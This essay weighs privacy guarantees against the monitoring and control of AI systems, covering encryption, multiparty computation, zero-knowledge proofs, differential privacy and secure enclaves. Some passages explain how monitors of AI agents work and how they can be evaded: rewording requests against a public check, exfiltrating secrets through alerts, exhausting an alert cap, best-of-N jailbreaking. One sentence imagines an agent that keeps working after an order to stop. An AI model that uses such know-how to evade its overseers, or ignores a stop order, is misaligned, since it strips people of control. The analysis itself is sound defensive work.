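# Information Security, Monitoring and Control of AI: What Can Be Guaranteed and Where They Conflict

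## Two questions about security and oversight

Information security means protecting data and computer systems from people who have no right to read, change or disrupt them. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what AI systems and their users do, and stepping in when something goes wrong. The two mostly help each other, since nobody can oversee a system that intruders can quietly alter. But they can also conflict, because an overseer needs to see what a system is doing and have some control over it, while security engineers spend much of their effort reducing the number of people who can see or control it.

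A large bank may want to use a provider's most capable AI model on its own work without the provider keeping anything it sends. Under this arrangement, usually called zero data retention (ZDR), the provider processes a request, returns the response and stores neither. A provider that stores prompts becomes one more trusted data vendor. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), the bank would then have to notify customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Other rules limit who may read privileged legal papers or non-public information, and the bank has cleared its own staff to read them but not the provider's.

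The provider wants records because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Aleah Houze, head of product policy at OpenAI, gave an example reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from the bank's own security team. They look suspicious only together, and a provider that deleted the first conversation can't connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds a case in which the records would protect the bank itself. If someone steals a customer's credentials, the thief's requests look like ordinary work until someone compares them with the account's past behaviour.

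Security chiefs from eight members of a US financial-sector group worked through this problem with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to settle who would store the data, who would hold the keys, how much an automated reviewer could see, and when a person could read anything. According to Help Net Security, the customers never objected to the monitoring itself, only to who would do it.

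The bank's case raises the question of whether anyone can still guarantee privacy and security once somebody has to monitor the system. A separate question is whether measures that secure an AI system can reduce people's control over it. Answering one does not answer the other. A measure that kept the bank's prompts perfectly secret might also prevent the provider from noticing that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had kept working after an order to stop. Or a developer might secure a model so tightly that no outside inspector could examine it, even with no customer's privacy at stake.

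Monitoring means collecting and examining information about what a system or its users do. Oversight is monitoring plus the authority and ability to act on the findings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by the same two parts, and warns that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Control is the ability of authorised people to observe, correct and stop an AI system. Loss of control means they can no longer reliably correct or stop it.

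### What security protects, and what privacy adds

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the official definitions of security's three conventional aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that information is protected against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can access and use information reliably and in time. For a log of the bank's prompts, confidentiality means that outsiders can't read it, integrity means that an intruder can't delete the lines that record the intrusion, and availability means that an investigator can get the log when it's needed.

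Computer scientists have a stricter definition of confidentiality, which shows where monitoring causes problems. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) presents it as a rule that secrets must not flow to public places. The formal property, noninterference, compares pairs of runs. Two states of a system are related, written s₁ ~ s₂, when an attacker cannot tell them apart, for instance because they differ only in the content of the bank's prompts. The secrets are safe if every step preserves this relation, so that if s₁ ~ s₂ and the two states move to s₁′ and s₂′, then s₁′ ~ s₂′.

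Suppose a monitor alerts the provider when the prompts look like an attack. If the alert goes out in one run but not the other, the provider can tell the runs apart, and strict noninterference fails. This holds for any monitor whose reports depend on the content. A weaker property can survive, in which information leaves only through one named channel, and Barthe also lists machine-checked proofs of that kind. It then matters how much information the channel carries. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes that the company receive only a safety signal, a limited report that gives an alert's category and severity instead of the content. If there were ten categories and four levels of severity, one alert would carry at most log₂ 40 bits, or a little over five. That is far less than a transcript carries, but it may be enough to embarrass a customer such as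 a bank.

All three aims depend on a list of authorised people, but they don't specify who should be on it. Much of the argument over monitoring is about who should be included.

Privacy concerns whose information is used and for what purpose, so even permitted use can violate it. NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* assigns unauthorised activity to security, and assigns to privacy the risks people face when others process their data, from collection to disposal. Smart electricity meters are the standard example. According to *Building the Bridge Between Privacy and Cybersecurity for Federal Systems* (Lefkovitz, Nadeau and colleagues, 2017), some communities objected to the meters mainly because the readings can reveal what people do at home, and less because they feared the utility would lose the data. Conversely, a trade secret needs confidentiality but raises no privacy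 issue. The bank's prompts contain both its own plans and information about customers who never agreed to let an AI provider see that information.

Monitoring for security can itself be a privacy problem. Lefkovitz and colleagues make this point about tools that continuously record staff activity. One of their proposed aims for privacy engineering is "disassociability", which means processing data without tying it to particular people or devices beyond what the system's operation requires. A monitor that looks for attacks spread over several accounts works by making such ties. Whether the system's operation requires them is a matter of judgement that encryption cannot settle. The BIS, the international institution that serves central banks, describes data privacy as people's ability to control their personal data, and its principles include limits on purpose and retention. Keeping everybody's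 prompts in case a few turn out to matter is hard to reconcile with either limit.

### Who watches whom

People who discuss "AI monitoring" tend not to distinguish between monitoring a system's users, the system itself, and the company that develops it, but each kind of monitoring puts different secrets at risk.

The provider normally monitors users through automated classifiers, backed by a few human reviewers. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, staff may open a business customer's conversation only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request. A log that reviewers cannot edit records each access. How much reviewers need to see depends on the attack. Login attempts and the timing of requests can point to a stolen key without anyone reading a prompt. Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations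 on a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, is harder to catch that way because a reviewer needs to compare the prompts to recognise the pattern. The secrets exposed by this monitoring belong to the user, the user's employer and third parties such as the bank's customers.

For the AI system, the watchers are its developer and whoever deploys it, and increasingly their instrument is another AI model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describe monitors that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. OpenAI goes further inside. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers screen patterns in a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer reads flagged work along with a random 5% of what passed the screen, and an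 investigating agent reconstructs suspicious episodes from transcripts. (Reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, and internal traffic from its coding tool Codex, skip the screen because of the classifiers' sensitivity and go straight to the reviewer.)

This kind of monitoring exposes both the data the agent was handling, which appears in the transcripts, and the developer's secrets, because reading the model's internal activity requires access to the model. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and that the data is held by several companies that do not share it. Not every overseer needs all of this data. In the medical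 examples that Gaube and colleagues use, a radiologist correcting one AI-written report needs that patient's case, while a designer checking whether the system has drifted can work from aggregate data.

Watching the developer is a job for outsiders, namely independent evaluators, government institutes and regulators. They need to know which models the company runs internally, what its own monitors cover and whether those monitors work. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, observe that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents inside these companies. They propose that independent evaluators work on the premises to test the company's claims about these monitors. Such access exposes the developer's own secrets, including unreleased models, technical methods and the gaps in its defences, which would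 also be useful to a thief. Some checks need less exposure. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, suggests that outsiders could verify claims about a model's confidential architecture without seeing it, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report falsehoods.

A measure that protects one of these parties may not help another, or may harm it. For example, if only the bank holds the logs, its customers' data is safer from the provider's staff, but the provider can see less of what its own agent does.

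### What counts as a guarantee

Companies use the word "guarantee" loosely. In the strict sense, a guarantee consists of a property, a list of assumptions and a class of attackers. For encrypted storage, the property might be that nobody without the key learns anything about the stored prompts except their length. The assumptions are that the cipher is as hard to break as cryptographers believe and that the key stays secret. The attackers are all those with less than a certain amount of computing power. A cryptographer would say, roughly, that for every attacker that runs for at most t steps, the chance of success exceeds that of a blind guess by at most ε. Because this covers every such attacker, it includes attacks that nobody thought of beforehand.

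A low observed failure rate is much weaker than a guarantee. Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests in testing. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 300 variations would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real variations on one prompt are not independent, so the figure is only indicative, but the attacker chooses the attempts, and their success rate may differ from the tester's average. The 297 or so blocked attempts would also be a clear sign of an attack if someone had kept a record of them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, concedes that every known method of AI oversight lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. The paper rightly recommends monitoring anyway, but the result should not be called a guarantee.

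*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) stresses that a proof covers only specific properties, in a specific model of the system, under specific assumptions. One example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and showed that it kept secrets confidential. Four years later, researchers published Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from tiny differences in processor timing. The proof contained no error, but its model of the machine left out timing.

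Assurances can be compared by what would break them. An assurance based on a proof breaks if an assumption is false or if the real system differs from the model in a way that matters, but no executive can change the theorem. A hardware assurance rests on a secure enclave, which is an area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's operator, and on attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the code inside the enclave. It breaks if someone defeats the isolation or steals the signing key, which may take skill and physical access but is possible.

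If a party breaches a contract, the injured side gets damages, but damages cannot make disclosed information secret again. The law can also override a contract or make exceptions to it. For example, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting, even for customers with zero retention.

A company policy can stop protecting a customer without anything failing, because the company can write a new one. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it began requiring 30-day retention of records for its strongest models. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that by November it was letting business customers hold those records themselves. Older models kept their original terms throughout, so the company broke no promise. A bank that had planned on the earlier rule applying to the next model needed a kind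 of assurance that a policy doesn't give.

Real products mix these kinds of guarantee, so protection that appears purely mathematical may also depend on people. Even when the bank holds the encryption keys, a scanner under ordinary encryption must have the text in readable form while it scans. During that time, the bank depends on whoever wrote and runs the scanner.

### How far each kind of evidence reaches

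A mathematical result can permanently establish what is possible or impossible under its assumptions, but not whether any product on sale meets those assumptions. In hardware tests, one successful attack disproves the claim that nobody can read an enclave, but a year of failed attacks doesn't prove it, because other attackers might succeed.

Detection statistics measure how often a monitor caught misbehaviour that testers had planted or already knew about. In live use, nobody knows all the misbehaviour there was to catch. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a NIST report that found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring deployed AI systems, so different companies' detection rates are hard to compare. Past cases of abused access and incident reports about AI systems prove that a failure can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, since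 undiscovered cases are missing and the accounts often come from organisations with a reputation to protect.

Retention rules are good evidence of what a provider has promised to do but weak evidence of what its servers do. A conceptual argument can show how security and control could conflict, but not how often they will. Studies of how outsiders can oversee developers draw mostly on proposals and on pilots with companies that agreed to take part, so they provide the least evidence about companies that would refuse.

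## What cryptography can guarantee when data must be checked

An ordinary scanner can't examine encrypted text until something decrypts it, and whoever runs the scanner could then read it. Several cryptographic methods avoid this exposure. Let x be the data, such as the bank's prompts, and f the check, a program that returns either "nothing" or a category of attack. The goal is for the provider to learn f(x) and nothing else about x.

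"Nothing else" is defined by comparison with a perfectly honest referee who receives x from the bank, computes f(x), tells the provider the answer and forgets the rest. A real protocol is as good as this referee if a program that knows only f(x) could fake the provider's side of the exchange so well that no feasible test could tell the fake from the original. The provider then can't extract anything from the real exchange that it couldn't have extracted from f(x) alone.

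### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data that it can't decrypt. In a simple version, the bank's secret key is a list of numbers s. To encrypt a number m, the bank draws a random list a and a small random error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e + Δm (mod q).

Here ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, q is a large fixed number, and Δ is a scaling factor that keeps m separate from the error. To decrypt, the bank subtracts ⟨a, s⟩ and rounds to remove the error. The scheme's security assumes that nobody without s can feasibly distinguish b from a random number.

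If the check is a weighted score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … of a prompt's features x₁, x₂ and so on, the provider multiplies each encrypted feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is a valid encryption of the score because the ⟨a, s⟩ terms add up just as the messages do. The errors add up too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers makes the errors grow much faster, so a long computation needs a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping to reduce them. Language models also contain steps that are neither additions nor multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Engineers usually replace these steps with polynomials, so the encrypted model only approximates the original.

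According to Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, the computer running the program gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between unless someone has broken the cryptography. Hiding the outputs is a problem for a monitor, because the provider computes the alert but can't read it until somebody with the key decrypts it. If the bank holds the key, it has to report its own alerts. If the provider holds the key, it can decrypt the prompts as well. A workable monitor would need either a key split so that neither side can decrypt alone, or proof from the bank that it decrypted honestly.

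The privacy of an encrypted chatbot depends on who holds the key. Belfort, a start-up from the Belgian university KU Leuven, put an encrypted chatbot called Bel-0 online for a three-day trial to mark ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. Creating a key takes an hour, so all visitors shared one, which the company stored, according to Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*. Belfort could therefore decrypt every conversation, even though its page promised that only the user could read the answer. The same page told visitors not to submit sensitive data.

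Bel-0 runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Clubic, citing figures from WIRED, reports that it produces about two words a second, compared with 140 for an ordinary chatbot, at more than 600 times the cost. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Themis, a system that ran a similar model over an encrypted input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Themis was 4.51 times faster than an earlier system, which took 1,651.9 seconds for the same job, so it needed about six minutes. Part of the burden is the size of the encrypted data. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), another encrypted Llama system, the best known attacks would take around 2¹²⁸ steps, but a single ciphertext holding 32,768 numbers can take up 29 megabytes, or nearly 900 bytes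 per number.

A monitor does not have to be a language model, however. HEIR, the Google compiler that Kun works on, converts existing models into programs that run on encrypted data. Help Net Security's *Google’s open-source HEIR lets AI work with data it can’t see* (2026) lists credit card fraud detection and network intrusion detection among HEIR's demonstrations. Small models like these could probably spot a stolen key from odd login times, but they would be poor at connecting a question about a software weakness with a later one about remote access.

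### Splitting data between servers

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) relies on several servers that do not pool their data. The bank splits each secret number into random-looking shares and gives one to each server. In arithmetic where only the last two digits count, it could split 7 into 62 and 45, whose sum, 107, ends in 07. Because the bank picks the 62 at random, neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. To add two secrets, each server adds the shares it holds.

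Multiplying takes some preparation. A setup step gives the servers shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal to each other d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are random. They then compute shares of

c + db + ea + de = (d + a)(e + b) = xy.

Each multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages, and a step like softmax takes many rounds of messages. At the end, the servers send the provider only their shares of f(x). The provider can add these together to read the alert, which it couldn't do with homomorphic encryption alone.

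If the servers pool their shares, they recover x at once. Most published systems also don't protect against a server that breaks the rules. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and their relatives on hidden data, using MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. Of these, 55 assume "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can. Only four handle parties who cheat. Semi-honesty may be a reasonable assumption about two companies with a contract, but it is harder to justify for a monitor meant to catch dishonest people. Even a protocol that withstands cheating servers can't guarantee that its input is genuine. A thief using the bank's account could send the model one prompt and submit a harmless one for checking.

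MPC is also slow. A mid-sized model that normally answers in under a second can take more than 60 seconds under MPC, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference* (2026). For models with 7 billion parameters, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites measurements of five minutes per token, and of eight minutes for a system that mixes MPC with homomorphic encryption. Two older systems needed about 60 and 285 gigabytes of communication. Newer work keeps reducing this overhead in modest steps. For example, *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the latency of BERT-large, a small text-analysis model, by about a quarter compared with the previous best system of its type.

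Das and colleagues found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while production models have more than a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours per token and need terabytes of communication for its one-time setup. Secure enclaves are appealing partly because they slow a model by less than 7% in the benchmarks that *Trusted Model Environment* cites.

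### Proving that the agreed check ran

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with the thief's false input. A prover computes y = f(x) privately and convinces a verifier that the answer is correct without showing x. To stop the prover from choosing a convenient x, both sides first fix a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the data with a random number mixed in. The commitment reveals nothing about the data, and nobody can feasibly match it to different data later.

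For the bank, this suggests the following arrangement. The provider reads each prompt in order to answer it, keeps only the commitment, and deletes the prompt and the random number. The bank stores both. At the end of the month, the bank runs f over all its conversations together and sends the provider the result, with a proof that its inputs match the commitments. It can't leave out the embarrassing conversation, and the provider receives no text. (The provider's promise to delete what it read while answering is still only a promise. The proof protects the later check.)

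To make such a proof short, cryptographers turn the computation into claims about polynomials. The sumcheck protocol, a common building block, checks the claim that a polynomial g in n variables adds up to T over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable, which it claims is the same sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = T, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to show in the same way that the sum with the first variable set to r equals g₁(r). After n rounds, the verifier only has to check one value of g.

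A prover who starts from a false total must send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so in each round a check at a random point, chosen from N values, misses the error with probability at most d/N. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these points from about 2¹²⁴ values and puts the whole system's chance of accepting a false proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, given standard assumptions about its hash function.

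Sable proved a run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. The best-known system for language models in 2024, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters in a 2026 comparison reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. At Sable's price, proving one check of 4,096 tokens every 15 minutes for a month would cost about $184. A bank could easily afford that, but its staff would surely send far more text. Sable's proof is also not zero-knowledge. It reveals some values from inside the computation, and Solberg recommends it for models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are already public. Each proof takes up 134.8 MiB.

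Anthropic's FlashProve keeps some information hidden while proving that replies came from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, and a verifier needs 17 to 21 seconds to check the 18.78-megabyte proof for a 1,024-token request. The process takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

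FlashProve, though, hides the model's weights from a verifier who already has the prompt and the reply. The bank needs to hide the prompt, while the check may be public. The same mathematics allows this, and the proof should take a similar amount of computing because the computation being proved is the same size, but FlashProve's measurements don't cover this case. Solberg notes that each FlashProve proof covers a single output token by default. That would matter less for a monitor that returns one label, because it needs only one token. The 1,024-token context limit would matter more, because an attack spread over several conversations would not fit.

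A proof also covers only the exact function the engineers wrote down. Both systems replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic won't promise that FlashProve's paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all match. Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged and proves only random samples of the work. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every response and still pass. Lowering that tolerance from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

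Checking a computation is much easier when nobody needs to hide the data. *Maverick* (2026) describes a protocol that let a laptop hand the heavy arithmetic of a 400-billion-parameter model to an untrusted server, check the results, and still generate 7 to 15 tokens a second.

### What the answer gives away

All these techniques hide everything about x except what f(x) reveals. Suppose a monitor reports every 15 minutes for 30 days, or 2,880 times, and each report is either "nothing" or one of 30 signals (for example, ten categories at three levels of severity). Each report has 31 possible values, so it can reveal at most log₂ 31 ≈ 4.95 bits. Over the month, the reports can reveal at most about 14,270 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes.

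An honest monitor would reveal much less. If it raises an alert once in 1,000 checks and all 30 signals are equally likely, the average information per check is

0.999 · log₂(1/0.999) + 0.001 · log₂(30,000) ≈ 0.016 bits,

which comes to 47 bits over the month if the checks are independent. Those bits are very unevenly spread. Each "nothing" carries 0.0014 bits and each alert nearly 15, so almost all of the information concerns the few customers whom the monitor flagged.

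The ceiling matters because f may not be honest. Somebody who controlled the check could make it copy secrets out through the alerts, and at 4.95 bits a time a 256-bit encryption key would take 52 reports, or 13 hours. A limit on alerts would prevent this. If the bank's software released at most five alerts a month, the number of possible monthly records would be

Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(2880, k) · 30ᵏ ≈ 2⁷⁵,

and the ceiling would fall from 14,270 bits to 75, whatever f did. The price is that the monitor goes silent after the fifth alert. An attacker could trigger five harmless ones on the first of the month and work undisturbed until the end of it.

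These figures also assume that the provider sees nothing except the scheduled report, but in practice it may see more. Das and colleagues point out that systems with encrypted inputs can still leak the length of the text, the number of tokens and the volume of traffic. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Song shows that if rounding sometimes prevents honest computations from yielding a proof, and the failures depend on hidden values, an observer who collects enough failures can learn about those values. Such leaks are why the monitor in the example has to send "nothing" on schedule. If it sent a message only when it found something, the exact time of the alert would give the provider extra information.

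The check reveals much more if an alert allows a reviewer to open the conversation, because f(x) then includes x itself for flagged conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. About 92% of the conversations that reviewers open will be innocent, even though the encryption works perfectly.

### Who chooses the check

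A cryptographic protocol reveals the output f(x) of whatever function f its operators load. If someone replaces the attack detector with a program that reports whether a prompt mentions a certain takeover target, the ciphertexts look the same, the reports have the same format, and every proof still verifies. If the new program returns its whole input and the reports have no length limit, the provider receives all of that input.

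The natural defence is to fix f in advance. Both parties sign a commitment to the approved version, and the bank's software refuses to release results from any other. Whoever can sign a new version then has the power to reveal data. But new attacks keep appearing, and a monitor that needs two companies' signatures for each update will lag behind them. Letting the provider update f alone in an emergency would solve the delay but remove the bank's guarantee. The companies may also not be free to choose f themselves. *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) discusses European proposals that would require machine-learning systems to scan virtually every private message, and under such a law the state would have a say in f.

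Customers have good reason to want f published, because the bank's lawyers must examine it to confirm that it looks for attacks and not for merger plans. If f is public, anyone can also recompute its commitment and confirm that it matches the program in use, as Solberg's system allows for open models. But an attacker can also download f, reword a request until f returns "nothing", and send only that version. The provider then sees no blocked attempts, because the attacker tested the earlier versions on a private copy.

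Cryptography can keep f secret from the customer and x secret from the provider at the same time, and 49 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed protect both the input and the model's weights. The bank must then accept a check that it can't read. A zero-knowledge proof could assure it of some narrow facts, for instance that the secret program has only 31 possible outputs and that every customer gets the same one. No proof can show that the program looks only for attacks, because nobody has a formal definition of an attack. (Anyone who had one would use it as f.)

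The likely compromise is an auditor who reads f in confidence and signs the cryptographic commitment to it. That seems sensible, but it makes the customer's assurance depend on the auditor's judgement and independence. f also becomes less secret with use, because attackers learn a little about what it detects each time they notice whether a request got an account suspended.

### Hiding each user while finding one

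Differential privacy takes a different approach to leakage. Instead of limiting who computes f, it adds randomness to the answer, so that the answer depends only slightly on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for everything belonging to one user. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private at the level of a user if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

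P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is small, an observer can hardly tell from the output what that user did. Unlike removing names, this guarantee holds no matter how much outside knowledge or computing power the observer has.

It also rules out singling anyone out. Take one account holder and keep everybody else's data fixed. In D this user is planning an attack, in D′ the same user is doing ordinary work, and S is the set of outputs that flag this user. The definition then gives

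P(flag | offender) ≤ e^ε · P(flag | innocent).

With ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor can flag an attacker with a probability of at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, so it would miss at least 997 attackers in 1,000. Some versions of the definition compare a user's data with no data. The factor is then e^(2ε), which raises the limit to about 0.74%. Splitting the month into more checks doesn't help, because the limit applies to the whole period for which the provider promises ε.

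This limit applies even to a cleverer detector, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the detector works. Raising ε loosens the limit but weakens privacy. Catching 90% of offenders with 0.1% false alarms takes e^ε ≥ 900, or ε of about 6.8. At that level, a single flag can multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by 900. A useful alarm needs to shift the odds by about that much, which is what differential privacy is designed to prevent. A common relaxation adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side, but permitting 90% detection at ε = 1 with the same false-alarm rate would require a δ of almost 0.9, which guarantees hardly any privacy.

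Differential privacy works much better for counting. For example, the provider might want to know how many business accounts showed signs of stolen credentials last week. One user can change the total by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the standard method typically adds random noise of one or two. With that much noise, the provider can still use a count of 200 to detect that an attack is spreading or that a detector has drifted, but not to identify which accounts to lock.

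So the bank can have a strong guarantee alongside monitoring if it asks for the right one. Under stated assumptions about the mathematics, the keys and the servers, cryptography can ensure that the provider learns only the output of the check, that the approved check ran on the prompts the bank really sent, and that a month's answers stay under a fixed number of bits. This is feasible now for small classifiers. For large language models, proofs are becoming practical, but computing on hidden data still takes hundreds of times too much processing for routine use.

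Other guarantees are impossible. A provider that receives alerts about the content of prompts necessarily learns something about that content. A monitor that reliably identifies an individual offender can't also keep offenders indistinguishable from innocent users. Encryption can't keep data secret from someone who can rewrite the check on their own and see its output.

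## Tests of secure hardware for private AI processing

A secure enclave avoids the slowness of computing on encrypted data by decrypting the bank's prompt, but only inside the enclave. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the chip encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, which protects them even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. Inside the enclave, an ordinary language model and monitor can work on the actual text at close to normal speed, but the bank has to trust hardware in somebody else's building.

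### A private request from start to finish

The process begins with the chip maker, which equips each chip with a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key. When an enclave starts, the chip computes a measurement m, a cryptographic fingerprint of the code it has loaded. The enclave creates a key pair of its own and keeps the private half inside. The chip then signs a statement

σ = Sign(m, pk, n),

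where pk is the enclave's public key and n is a random number that the bank's software has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. This signed statement is the attestation.

The bank's software encrypts the prompt with pk only if the signature leads back to the maker's certificate, m matches a version of the code that the bank accepts, and n is the number it sent. The signed statement must include pk, because otherwise the operator could forward an attestation from a real enclave, attach its own key, and read everything the bank sends.

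Inside the enclave, a safety classifier checks the prompt, the model generates an answer, and the classifier checks the answer. The enclave then encrypts the answer for the bank and erases its working memory. If the enclave is built correctly, only the encrypted answer and any safety signal leave it.

The provider also needs to protect the model's weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which both sides attest to each other before the provider releases the key to the encrypted model. The enclave then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. Anthropic describes the same principle for its own design, in which attestation determines exactly which software may use the encryption keys. Large models run on graphics processors or other accelerators, so the protected area has to cover those as well. A paper by Anthropic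 and the security firm Pattern Labs describes two ways to do this. The accelerator can have its own built-in protection, or an enclave on the main processor can act as a bridge to it.

The bank still has to trust a good many people:

- The chip maker could certify a fake chip, or make a real one with a flaw.
- The author of the enclave's code could write a program that leaks.
- Anyone who holds a key to the stored data can read those data without going near the enclave.
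- Whoever signs updates can replace good code with bad.
- The author of the bank's own client software could leave out the three checks, and the provider often supplies that software.
- The data-centre operator has the machine within reach. (It can also switch the machine off, because an enclave doesn't protect availability.)

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds the outside companies that carry the traffic and the systems that monitor for abuse. It concludes that these services don't offer a true guarantee the way end-to-end encryption does. That seems right, because with end-to-end encryption the server never has the readable text, so a flaw in its chip can't expose it.

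### What Apple and OpenAI have built

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's processor. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), by Apple's security engineers, sets out the system's requirements. The servers may use a person's data only to answer that person's request. Nobody else, including Apple's staff, may see the data, even during processing, and none of it may remain afterwards, including in logs. Apple therefore left out the remote login that administrators normally use to repair a server. Logs and metrics can leave the machine only in formats Apple has specified beforehand.

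Another requirement is that an attacker shouldn't be able to get one person's data without attacking the whole system. An outside company relays each request so that Apple doesn't see the user's IP address, and the component that picks a server gets no information identifying the user. An attacker who has broken into one server therefore can't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

Outsiders can check a fair amount of the software on Apple's servers, but they can't inspect the hardware. Apple records the measurement of every production version in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, and its devices won't encrypt data for a server whose measurement isn't there. Apple also publishes the software images, offers researchers a virtual version to run on a Mac, has released source code for some components, and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Researchers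 can't open the servers, so they can't confirm for themselves that the chips in Apple's data centres match the description. They have to rely on Apple, which designs the chips, writes the code on both ends, signs the updates and runs the machines. If Apple used its software to betray users, the log would hold lasting evidence, but Apple might be able to betray them through the hardware without leaving any.

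*OpenPcc* (2026) argues that nobody else can adopt Apple's system because it depends on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem. The paper also argues that Apple's system and Google's similar service both have design faults. The paper's system runs on enclaves that anyone can buy.

Under Apple's requirements, nobody but the user may learn anything from a request, so the enclave can refuse a harmful request but can't report it. That may be acceptable for a service that mostly summarises messages and rewrites emails, but it would be much harder to accept for a model that can break into company networks. The makers of such models want the enclave to release some information about harmful requests.

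OpenAI has been testing Private Inference, a design for business customers, since 25 November 2026. The system, which the company first presented in September, keeps prompts and responses encrypted while isolated hardware processes them in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the product page promises "verifiable" controls and lists the service as an alpha version without a price. In a job advertisement for engineers who build such systems, OpenAI describes its aim as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI".

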